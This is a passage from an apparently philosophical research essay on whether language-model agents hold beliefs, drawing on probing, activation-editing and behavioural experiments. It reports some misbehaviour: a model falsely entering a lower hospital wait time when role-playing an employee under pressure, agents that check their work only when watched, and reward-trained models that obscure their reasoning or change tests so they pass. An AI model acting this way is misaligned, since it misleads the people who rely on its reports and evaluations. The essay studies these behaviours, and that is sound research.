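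Editing the activations was much less effective. Pushing them in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than pushing them in a random direction did. Even replacing the activations for the last 12 tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's move in only 20.8% of cases.

These results show that the model's written reasoning strongly affects what it does, but they give little evidence about whether it uses its representation of the grid. The activation edits targeted the choice of move, not the agent's position, and Okcu and colleagues had no edit that they already knew would work on this model. The added sentence recommended a move, so the model may have followed it as an instruction. A sentence that made a false claim about the grid, such as that a certain corridor is blocked, would be a better test of belief because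 the model would have to work out what the claim meant for its route.

Sobotka and colleagues edited the estimates themselves by pushing a model's activations towards a different estimate of the opponent's strategy. The model's play moved in the right direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In a poker game, the same kind of edit had hardly any effect on GPT-OSS-20B. Writing an estimate into the prompt changed the models' play much more, but did not reliably help them earn more. So these models' estimates have some influence on what they do, but the models often fail to choose well even when given one in the prompt.

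### Working out the right action and taking another

An earlier experiment seems to show a model working out what to do and then not doing it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma2 27B a set of buttons with unknown average rewards and told it to follow a standard rule for exploration. The rule scores each button by adding its average reward so far to a bonus, which is larger the less often the model has pressed that button. An untried button has an infinite score, so the rule requires trying every button at least once. The model had to write out the rule, calculate the scores and press the button with the highest score.

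The agent correctly calculated which button the rule favoured 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time. Schmied and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap".

Their sample reply suggests instead that the model drew the wrong conclusion from its calculation and then acted on that conclusion. The model had tried only the blue and green buttons. It gave green a score of about 1.47 and the untried buttons infinite scores, and noted that it would explore those later. Then it wrote that green had the highest score, and pressed green. The researchers counted the reply as knowing the right action because they looked only at the scores. If many of the other failures were like this one, the model more often contradicted itself in writing than acted against its own conclusion about what to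 do.

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train two smaller versions of Gemma2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on their own reasoning and the rewards it led to. Both earned more after training. The 2-billion-parameter model went from trying about 40% of the ten buttons in a run to about 50%, and a bonus during training for pressing an untried button raised this to 70%. The researchers conclude that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but they had measured that gap only in the largest model, which they did not train. Training could also have made the models try more buttons merely by giving them a habit of trying new things.

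*PaperGuide* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. On a similar task with three options, it compares Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct with a model of the same size trained to search and read scientific papers. When the trained model's reasoning identified the best option, it chose that option 50.3% of the time, compared with 41.6% for Qwen. The improvement is modest, and the two models' reasoning was correct only 16.5% and 13.7% of the time.

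Larger models seem to do better when they can reason. In *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), models judged whether a task required an outside tool and then either called one or did not. The measure is the share of tasks where the model judged correctly but acted wrongly, minus the share where it judged wrongly but acted correctly. On tasks that all required a tool, this was 42.58 percentage points for a version of Qwen3 235B that answers directly and 1.96 for a version that reasons first. A score near zero could also occur if both kinds of mismatch were equally common, but the large difference between the versions suggests that the first often did not act on its judgements.

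### Weakness of will, habits and slips

People often act against what they believe. Someone may think that another drink will ruin the next day and order it anyway. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or akrasia, and it usually involves a strong competing desire. The driver who turns towards the office out of habit, by contrast, has no wish to go there. We do not doubt the belief in either case, because it shows in other things the person does. The drinker may set a second alarm and cancel a morning meeting, and the driver turns round on noticing the mistake.

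Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, looked for something like weakness of will in models. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes. A figure below 30 would earn the hospital a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. The model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently chose the honest figure when asked what Dana should do, but when told that it was Dana, it falsely entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts. In about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's screening, the model made the choice it had judged wrong. It did so less often in matching scenarios without the pressure.

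The effect of the pressure resembles temptation, but the model reasoned before giving its judgement and had to choose its action with a single letter. When it reasoned about the stakes before acting, its choices came closer to its judgements. The model may also have been predicting what a worried employee would do, in which case the false entry was role-play. And the judgement is about what is right, so even real weakness of will would leave the model's factual beliefs intact, and in every version it could believe that the wait was 38 minutes.

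The gap also depended on training. Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B showed this gap, but Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of it in Tulu 3, which another organisation had trained from the same original parameters. So a model's failure to act on its own judgement can come from its later training rather than from a limit in what it learned from text.

Sobotka and colleagues found a failure that looks more like a slip. The models they tested strongly favoured the action labelled "A". When A was the best reply to the decoded estimate, a model often gave it a probability above 90%, but when B was best, its probability was much lower and varied widely. When the researchers swapped the labels, the models favoured the action now labelled "A", though neither the payoffs nor the opponent gave them a reason to prefer a letter. The gap is smaller in newer models. GPT-5.4 mini mostly closed it in games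 with two actions, but it reappeared in games with three.

### Five explanations for a mismatch

Suppose an agent says there is a wall to its right and then moves right. At least five explanations are possible, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | What would favour it |
|---|---|
| The agent has no belief about the wall | Its answer changes with the wording of the question, and adding or removing the wall has no regular effect on its routes |
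| It has different beliefs in different contexts | A copy made just before the move, with the same text in its context, says that the way is open |
| It believes the wall is there, but the belief fails to control the move | It plans other routes around the wall, and the error becomes rarer when it has time to reason or when the moves have different names |
| Its report is insincere or inaccurate | Its other actions all fit an open path, and its report changes with who is asking or what it gains by the answer |
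| It has a different goal | It also chooses other actions that would serve that goal, even when they cost it something |

The idea that Okcu and colleagues' model has no beliefs about walls is the least plausible of the five. Across 33 states from a set of failures, the model answered 93.9% of questions about neighbouring walls correctly. The move it preferred during its reasoning was among the best available 76.7% of the time, which would be hard to achieve if walls did not affect its choices. An occasional collision does not outweigh this evidence that it has beliefs about walls.

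The possibility that the agent believes different things in different contexts is harder to rule out, because the instance that reported the wall was not the one that walked into it. Smolin and Wilder's branching method would help, as long as the copy receives all the original reasoning up to the move. Even then, asking the copy about the wall could prompt it to look at the grid again. An experimenter could check for this by asking a second copy an unrelated question before it moves. If only the copy asked about the wall avoids it, the original had probably not taken the wall into account.

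Sobotka and colleagues studied five hidden facts in their games, and for four of them the probes were more accurate than the models' own statements. A model may therefore have better information than it reports, and an observer who relied on its statements could mistake a sensible move for an inconsistent one. To call a false report insincere, we would also want to see that it helped the model get something, and that the model stopped making it when it no longer helped.

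An agent that walks into walls might have a different goal, which seems far-fetched but can be tested. In Okcu and colleagues' grid, moving into a wall leaves the agent where it is, so an agent that wanted to stay put would have a reason to do it. If the experimenter added a command to wait, that agent should use it instead. A different goal is a much more natural explanation for the model in Dana's place, since keeping the job is an obvious one. If the model has that goal, it should make the false entry less often when the bonus pays for other people's jobs but not Dana's.

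The best evidence of a belief that fails to control action is that the models could say what the opponent was likely to do, but a preference for the letter A still affected their choices. The letter was irrelevant to both their estimates and the payoffs. A representationalist can accept this as an ordinary failure of a state that guides other choices. An interpretationist can allow for some mistakes too, but the more often an agent ignores a supposed belief when choosing, the less that belief helps to predict its choices.

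Developers could try to remove such mismatches by rewarding agents when their statements and actions agree. Agolli points out a problem with a similar proposal, rewarding an agent when its conclusions agree with its own assessment of them. The agent might reason better, or it might just learn to approve whatever it concluded. Similarly, an agent that kept walking into walls could learn to report that the way was clear.

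## Whether training on human behaviour spoils the evidence

An agent that learned to report a clear path because such reports earned a reward would sound consistent without knowing the maze any better. Pre-training could have a similar effect on a much larger scale, because developers train language models on records of people making plans, checking facts, being surprised and correcting their mistakes. A model may have learned these patterns, and an agent built on it could then display them whether or not it believes anything.

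### The gaming problem for feelings

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch (2023), in *What Has Feelings?*, raised this problem about sentience, the capacity to feel. They start from research on animal pain, which relies on behavioural markers. An animal may nurse a wound, or avoid a place where it was hurt and prefer one where it received a painkiller. It may also give up something it values to avoid an unpleasant stimulus, but only once the stimulus is strong enough. No marker is decisive, but each makes pain more likely, just as a symptom makes a disease more likely.

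In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine leaked conversations in which the chatbot LaMDA described a deep fear of being turned off. Such words from a person would be good evidence of fear. But LaMDA's training text contained many descriptions of feelings and many clues about which ones people find believable, so it could have produced a convincing description of fear without feeling anything.

Andrews and Birch say that a system games a marker of sentience when it uses human-produced data to imitate behaviour that persuades people it is sentient, although it is not. The system doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. The problem also extends beyond words. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that makes pained faces when pressed, so that trainee doctors can learn how much force to use. The same face on a person would be good evidence of pain, but the robot only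 converts a pressure reading into an expression modelled on a human one. So watching an agent's tool calls instead of a chatbot's words does not by itself remove the problem.

### The same problem for belief

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the gaming problem as affecting markers of mental properties in general, which would include markers of belief.

1. A pattern of behaviour is evidence of belief only if it is more likely in a system that has beliefs than in one that has none.
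2. Human text records the patterns that researchers treat as markers of belief, such as planning, checking, surprise and correction.
3. A model trained to continue such text is about as likely to produce these patterns if it has no beliefs as if it has them.
4. So these patterns are little or no evidence that a language-model agent has beliefs.

The argument is weakest in claiming that the patterns are about as likely without beliefs, because this depends on how closely a pattern has to fit the situation. A model can easily learn from text that programmers say "let me check the tests" before they edit anything. It is harder to learn from text alone to run the one test that bears on a new fault, skip it when the log already contains the answer, and open a different file depending on the result. Human text can explain why an agent opens files at all, but not fully why it opens a particular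 file in a project that nobody has written about. Something in the agent has to connect the error message with the choice, though it might be only a learned rule to open whatever file an error message names.

A separate problem, which Friedman and Duede mention, is that an agent may behave differently because it suspects a test. An agent that checks its work only when it detects an observer would mislead researchers about what it does at other times. But if it responded this way to many signs of a test, it would seem to represent its situation and act accordingly, which is some evidence of belief. A model that has merely absorbed a human habit of checking would check with or without an observer. Disguising the test would therefore reduce the agent's suspicion but not help with the gaming problem.

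### How much force a marker loses

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a marker supports the claim that a system has beliefs:

ratio = Pr(marker | beliefs) / Pr(marker | no beliefs).

To update the odds that the system has beliefs after seeing the marker, we multiply them by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose the marker is that a system looks for information only when it is missing. The table assumes an even chance, before this evidence is counted, that each system has beliefs. Its numbers are all invented.

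| System and task | Chance of marker with beliefs | Chance of marker without beliefs | Ratio | New probability of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat in a controlled experiment | 80% | 10% | 8 | 89% |
| Agent on a familiar kind of task | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 57% |
| Agent on a task unlike anything in its training text | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |

The behaviour is the same in every row. The agent's behaviour is weaker evidence of belief on the familiar task because a system without beliefs could more easily have learned it from human text. The rat's figure of 10% depends on good experimental controls. Without them, a simple association might produce the marker too, and the ratio would be much lower.

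Researchers who study animals can strengthen a weak case by collecting several markers. If the rat showed a second, independent marker with a ratio of 8, the odds would rise to 64 to 1. This works less well for the agent, because a model that copied one human habit has probably copied others. Suppose that, among systems that show the first marker, 80% of those with beliefs and 80% of those without also show the second. The second marker then adds no evidence. Andrews and Birch draw a similar contrast for sentience. When a crab shows a long and varied list of pain markers, they think the best explanation is that it feels pain, since the crab did not know the list and had nothing to gain by matching it.

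They also hold that a marker loses its evidential value once a system can game it. That is too strong as a general rule, at least for belief. A marker loses all its value only if the ratio falls to 1, which means the marker is as likely in a system without beliefs as in one with them. Training on human text can make a marker more likely in a system without beliefs and still leave it less likely there than in a system with them.

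### Whether copying the whole pattern would be enough

Few people think that a pained face is pain, so it is easy to see how a system could show the face without being in pain. The relation between belief and behaviour is more controversial. Interpretationists hold that a system that reproduced the whole pattern of belief-guided action would have beliefs, even if it had learned every part of the pattern from people.

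The robotic patient reproduces only a fragment of how people in pain behave. A program that printed "I'd better check" before every answer would likewise reproduce only a fragment of how people with beliefs behave, and crediting it with beliefs would not help us predict what it did next. An interpretationist still has a practical reason to be cautious about agents trained on human text. Researchers see only a sample of an agent's behaviour, and if all of it comes from situations that people have often described, the pattern may not hold in other situations.

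A representationalist can accept that an agent reproduces the whole pattern and still ask what produces it. Shanahan's *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) compares a similar doubt about consciousness to Hilary Putnam's argument about a perfect actor, who could imitate a mental state flawlessly without being in it. Shanahan adds that the mechanisms behind an AI agent's imitation might turn out to be functionally equivalent to those behind human behaviour.

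This seems more likely for belief than for pain. An actor can groan convincingly without being hurt. But to imitate someone searching for a lost key, and go to the right drawer whenever the clues pointed there, an actor would have to work out where the key was. Imitating successful action in new situations requires some way of keeping track of the facts. That makes the kind of state a representationalist requires more plausible, though it does not guarantee one.

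The gaming problem returns in full for a dispositionalist who counts conscious experience as part of belief. Schwitzgebel holds a view of this kind, and he and Jeremy Pober have developed a related argument about consciousness. Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) start from the viceroy butterfly, which on the traditional account gains protection by looking like the poisonous monarch. They define a consciousness mimic as a system whose surface features suggest consciousness but are best explained as modelled on the surface features of something else, for an audience that responds to those features. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) base their case on inference to the best explanation, without relying on any particular theory of consciousness.

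A chatbot that describes its fears fits this definition better than a coding agent does, because its description succeeds if people find it convincing. When a coding agent repairs a login page, the repair succeeds only if users can log in, however closely the agent resembles a programmer. Resemblance might explain the agent's style of work, but to explain the repair we also need to know how the agent found the fault.

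Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, consider a broader family of arguments that use a model's causal history to explain away its apparent mind. They think these arguments are inconclusive, and that people may attribute beliefs and desires to a model unless there is a specific reason not to. They think these states require less of a system than consciousness does. This is a reasonable reply to someone who denies that a model has beliefs merely because it is a machine, but a weaker reply to the gaming problem, which gives a specific reason to doubt particular markers.

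### Modelling a believer

A language model could also learn to track what people believe without believing it. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model can predict a document more easily if it infers the document's author's beliefs and goals. For instance, a writer who has just claimed that rutabagas are sentient will probably continue differently from a botanist.

Andreas illustrated this with an invented encyclopedia. Some authors believed one set of claims, some believed a second set, and some believed both, including the contradictions. Each article had one author and listed ten claims. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 of these articles without identifying their authors. Of the articles the model then produced, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% fitted the second, and the rest fitted only the third. A probe of the model's internal state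 at the fifth token identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the model's internal state to the average for the first kind of author, it produced that author's claims 89% of the time.

The model's articles contradicted one another, so the model as a whole believed neither set of claims. Andreas concludes that when a model learns from people who disagree, any beliefs belong to the individual agents it represents in a particular context. The same could apply to larger models. In a study Andreas cites, researchers asked models questions whose most common answer on the internet is false. A prompt that presented the answers as the work of a careful Professor Smith raised the share of true answers from about 38% to 58%, while a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. An answer may therefore show what a certain character would say rather than what the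 model itself believes.

In people, modelling a believer is clearly different from being one. A detective who knows that a safe is full can work out that a suspect thinks it is empty. The detective uses the suspect's belief to predict what the suspect will do, but acts on her own belief that the safe is full. The difference is less clear in a model that only continues text, because its representation of the author's beliefs may be the only thing like a belief that shapes what it writes.

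Andreas holds that such representations are related to a model's text as a person's mental states are related to what they say. Some of the evidence comes from Belinda Li and colleagues, who edited models' representations of beakers in descriptions of simple experiments. The models then wrote actions that fitted the change. For example, they never wrote an instruction to pour out a beaker that the edit had emptied. But Andreas claims only that, in such contexts, a model has beliefs in the sense that a robot's planning software does.

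When a harness carries out the model's output, the representation does more of what a belief does. Suppose an agent takes on the character of a programmer who thinks the fault is in a certain file. The harness opens the actual file and returns its contents, and the agent looks elsewhere if the code is fine. The representation guides the search and changes with the results. On an interpretationist view, it is hard to say what more a belief would need, even if the agent began by modelling someone else.

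An experimenter could separate an agent's belief from that of a character it portrays by giving the agent evidence that the character ignores. Suppose the prompt describes a programmer who is convinced that a fault is in the database, although the log shows that it is in the login code. One copy of the agent has to write what the programmer does next, and another has to fix the fault. If the first copy sends the programmer to the database while the second opens the login code, the agent can distinguish what the character believes from what the evidence supports. If the second copy also goes to the database, the character's belief seems to be controlling the repair, and it would be harder to credit the agent with its own belief about the fault.

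### Tasks that people have not described

One way to weaken the gaming problem is to look for markers in situations that human text does not cover, much as Hershberger tested chicks with a retreating food bowl. An experimenter could give an agent tools with meaningless names and newly invented effects, then run the devaluation test with them. If the agent adjusted at once, it could not be repeating what someone had done with the same tools.

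The agent might still be repeating a more general pattern, since human text is full of stories in which a person learns that a supply has gone bad and switches to another. It could recognise that pattern despite the invented names and complete it. But it would have to use what it had learned during the experiment to work out which tool corresponded to the bad supply. Copying would then explain less of the result, but still some of it.

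Publishing a new test of belief also weakens it, because later models may train on it. Andrews and Birch point out that some models would soon be training on their own essay, so if a model produced one of the essay's examples, that would be no evidence of sentience. Outside researchers can rarely search a leading model's training data for material similar to a test. Removing all human text from the data would avoid the problem, but the resulting system would not be the kind of language model whose beliefs are in question.

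A failure on a new task is harder to interpret than a success. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. This pattern suggests the student memorised answers or cheated. But they warn against reading too much into isolated failures, because someone can have an ability and fail to show it. An agent might understand what the invented tools do and still fail because it cannot parse an unfamiliar command format. The experimenter should first check that the agent can use the format in an easy task.

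### Behaviour learned from reward

Another approach is to study behaviour that an agent learned through reward rather than from human examples. According to *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025), developers who want the strongest possible player can use reinforcement learning without any human knowledge, while those who want a player that resembles a person do better with records of human games. If an agent trained without human games learns to scout before it attacks, it does so because scouting led to reward, since it had no human players to copy.

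Language-model agents are a mixed case because their reinforcement learning starts from a model already trained on human text. The rewards may only make the model use one human pattern more often. It would help to compare versions of the model from before and after this training, as Højmark and colleagues did to study what o3 was aiming at. A way of searching that almost never appeared before the training, and that human programmers do not use, would be hard to explain as copying.

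Rewards can also lead to a new kind of gaming. Smith and colleagues warn that a model might learn to seem convincing to another model that scores it, to obscure its reasoning when the reward depends on that reasoning, or to change tests so that they pass. If a grader gave high marks for looking careful, an agent could learn to write long accounts of its checks without using what it found.

Behaviour learned from reward is therefore better evidence when the reward depends on a result the agent cannot fake, such as winning a game. Such behaviour still does not establish belief, because rewards also produce habits, as they did in Adams's most practised rats. A researcher would still need something like the devaluation test.

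### Errors that people do not make

A system that only copied people should mostly make human mistakes. When people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, they readily answer "two" without noticing that the story is about Noah. Grzankowski and colleagues report that early or small language models often did the same. The models may have learned the usual answer to a familiar question, or they may have overlooked a detail that almost fits, as people do. We can't tell which from the shared mistake alone. The mistake isn't evidence against belief either, since people who make it have many beliefs about the story.

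Other mistakes are unlike human ones. Language models have had trouble counting the letter *r* in "strawberry", which is easy for anyone who can spell the word. Grzankowski and colleagues trace this to tokens, the chunks of text that a model receives as input. A model might receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters. They compare the failure to a limit of perception rather than of thought. Because the mistake comes from the form of the input, copying people is a poor explanation for it.

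But a strange error does not show that a system has beliefs, because a broken calculator makes strange errors too. Better evidence would be an error with a cause that people do not share and effects that a false belief would explain. Suppose an agent misreads the length of a wall in a text maze because of how the text is split into tokens. If it planned every route from several starting points as if the wall were longer than it is, and corrected all the routes after learning the true length, neither copying nor random malfunction would explain the results well. Arghal and colleagues took a step in this direction by comparing wrong moves with a decoded map, but they did not control what the model got wrong.

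### Looking inside the model

Andrews and Birch think that a good test of sentience in AI will have to detect deep features that the system cannot game, such as the computations it performs or the form of its representations. They admit that no current theory of consciousness identifies these features reliably, because researchers built these theories around human evidence. The starting point for belief is somewhat better, because Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions already describe what a belief-like representation should do without relying on a complete theory of the mind.

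*No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) checks what models say about themselves against their internal states, using classifiers trained to detect what the models believe. The models generally denied being sentient, and the classifiers indicated that they believed their denials. This is better evidence than the denials alone, because the training text contains both claims and denials of sentience. But the result depends on the classifiers detecting belief rather than something that usually accompanies it.

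Friedman and Duede argue that researchers cannot establish this by examining a model's internals alone. Besides the difficulty of distinguishing belief from acceptance, they point out that researchers may mislabel what a probe detects. A probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones might detect whether a sentence sounds reasonable, or whether most experts believe it, because these features nearly always coincide with truth in the training examples. In the Othello studies, results depended on whether researchers labelled the pieces as black and white or as the current player's and the opponent's. Researchers may therefore find the categories they expect and miss the ones the model uses.

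They borrow two comparisons from an argument about neuroscience by John Krakauer and colleagues. The first is that someone who studied only an ostrich feather would be unlikely to discover flight, and would have to see birds flapping their wings before asking how feathers help. The second is about weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark by producing an electric field. When two fish meet, they adjust their fields to avoid jamming each other. Scientists had mapped this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching fish catch prey that signals from prey reach a small part of the body, and that signals across the whole body are mainly communication. They then tested the narrower signals and found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

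These examples show that researchers can learn from behaviour what an internal mechanism is for, but not that behaviour alone is enough, and Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods can contribute. They propose varying a model's training, prompts, tools and accumulated text and observing what it does. In one study they cite, researchers asked models for a view, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and then gave them a choice between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had read about or debated the question, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede think this is useful to know even if the models have no beliefs. As evidence of belief, however, it is very vulnerable to gaming, because people often change their minds after a debate and act accordingly, and models are trained on writing that describes this.

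Researchers turn to a model's internals because its behaviour might be copied, and they need behaviour to tell what the internals represent. This may look circular, but the two can support each other if each yields a prediction that the other could prove wrong. Suppose a probe seems to find the internal state that represents where an agent takes a faulty file to be. Researchers edit that state to represent a different folder, without changing anything the agent can read. If the state is a belief, the agent should search that folder, direct a colleague to it and drop a plan that relied on the old location. After finding the folder empty, it should revise the state.

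Human text could have taught the agent what people do when they believe a file is in a certain folder, but it could not by itself make the agent do all these things after an edit to one internal state. Friedman and Duede call for a severe test, the philosopher Deborah Mayo's term for a test that a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. In terms of likelihood ratios, an agent without beliefs would have a very low chance of passing such a test. The planned combination of editing and behavioural evidence would come closer to this standard than either could alone.

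### How the problem differs for animals

Animals also have a history that shapes their behaviour. Natural selection produced the plover's broken-wing display, and experimenters reward rats for days before testing them. Heyes and Dickinson warn that evolved behaviour looks rational in ordinary conditions. This is similar to the gaming problem, since in both cases something other than belief could have produced the marker. The usual remedy for animals is to change the situation so that a fixed response goes wrong, which is also one of the better remedies for agents.

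But natural selection and pre-training favour different things. A wild rat that finds food is more likely to survive, whether or not anyone would say it has beliefs. Pre-training favours output that resembles what people wrote, and people's beliefs affected almost everything they wrote. A rat's behaviour can look as if belief produced it because behaviour of that kind is useful, while a model's can look that way because the model learned to imitate it. Reinforcement learning that rewards real results is closer to the rat's situation. Dogs may be somewhat closer to the model's, since people have probably preferred to breed dogs that seemed to understand them.

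The same test can therefore provide different evidence about animals and language models. In an experiment described in Scientific American, researchers gave hermit crabs electric shocks of varying strength to find out when they would abandon their shells. Birch and other researchers later based a study of language models on this kind of work. Unlike the crabs, the models had been trained on text about what people will give up to avoid pain. Birch also notes that a language model has no body whose behaviour researchers could observe. Giving a model tools partly removes that difference, but the model has still learned from human accounts.

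Animals trained to behave like people are a closer parallel. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares current research on scheming by AI systems, meaning the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend, with earlier attempts to teach apes language. It criticises the ape research for crediting animals with human traits too readily, relying on anecdotes and lacking a strong theory. An ape trained to sign may use a sign correctly because doing so has brought it food before. Its signing is weaker evidence of what it believes than a wild ape's search for fruit, even though the signing looks more human.

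We also have reasons other than behaviour to credit animals with beliefs. Rats have brains built on the same general plan as ours, which makes it more likely that similar behaviour has a similar cause. Andrews and Birch would take pain markers seriously in a computer that reproduced an animal's brain neuron by neuron, because its organisation would match the animal's. A language model matches human output but wasn't built to match the human brain, so there is much less support of this kind for crediting it with beliefs.

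Finally, researchers can control what an animal has had the chance to learn. Clayton and Dickinson raised their jays by hand and let only some of them discover that worms go bad. Nobody can train a leading language model on human text and leave out every account of food going bad, or of people changing their plans when it does. Researchers can come closer with small models, as Li and colleagues did when they withheld every Othello game with a certain opening. A small agent trained on a limited world, with no examples of anyone searching for something that had moved, would be the nearest equivalent to a hand-raised jay.
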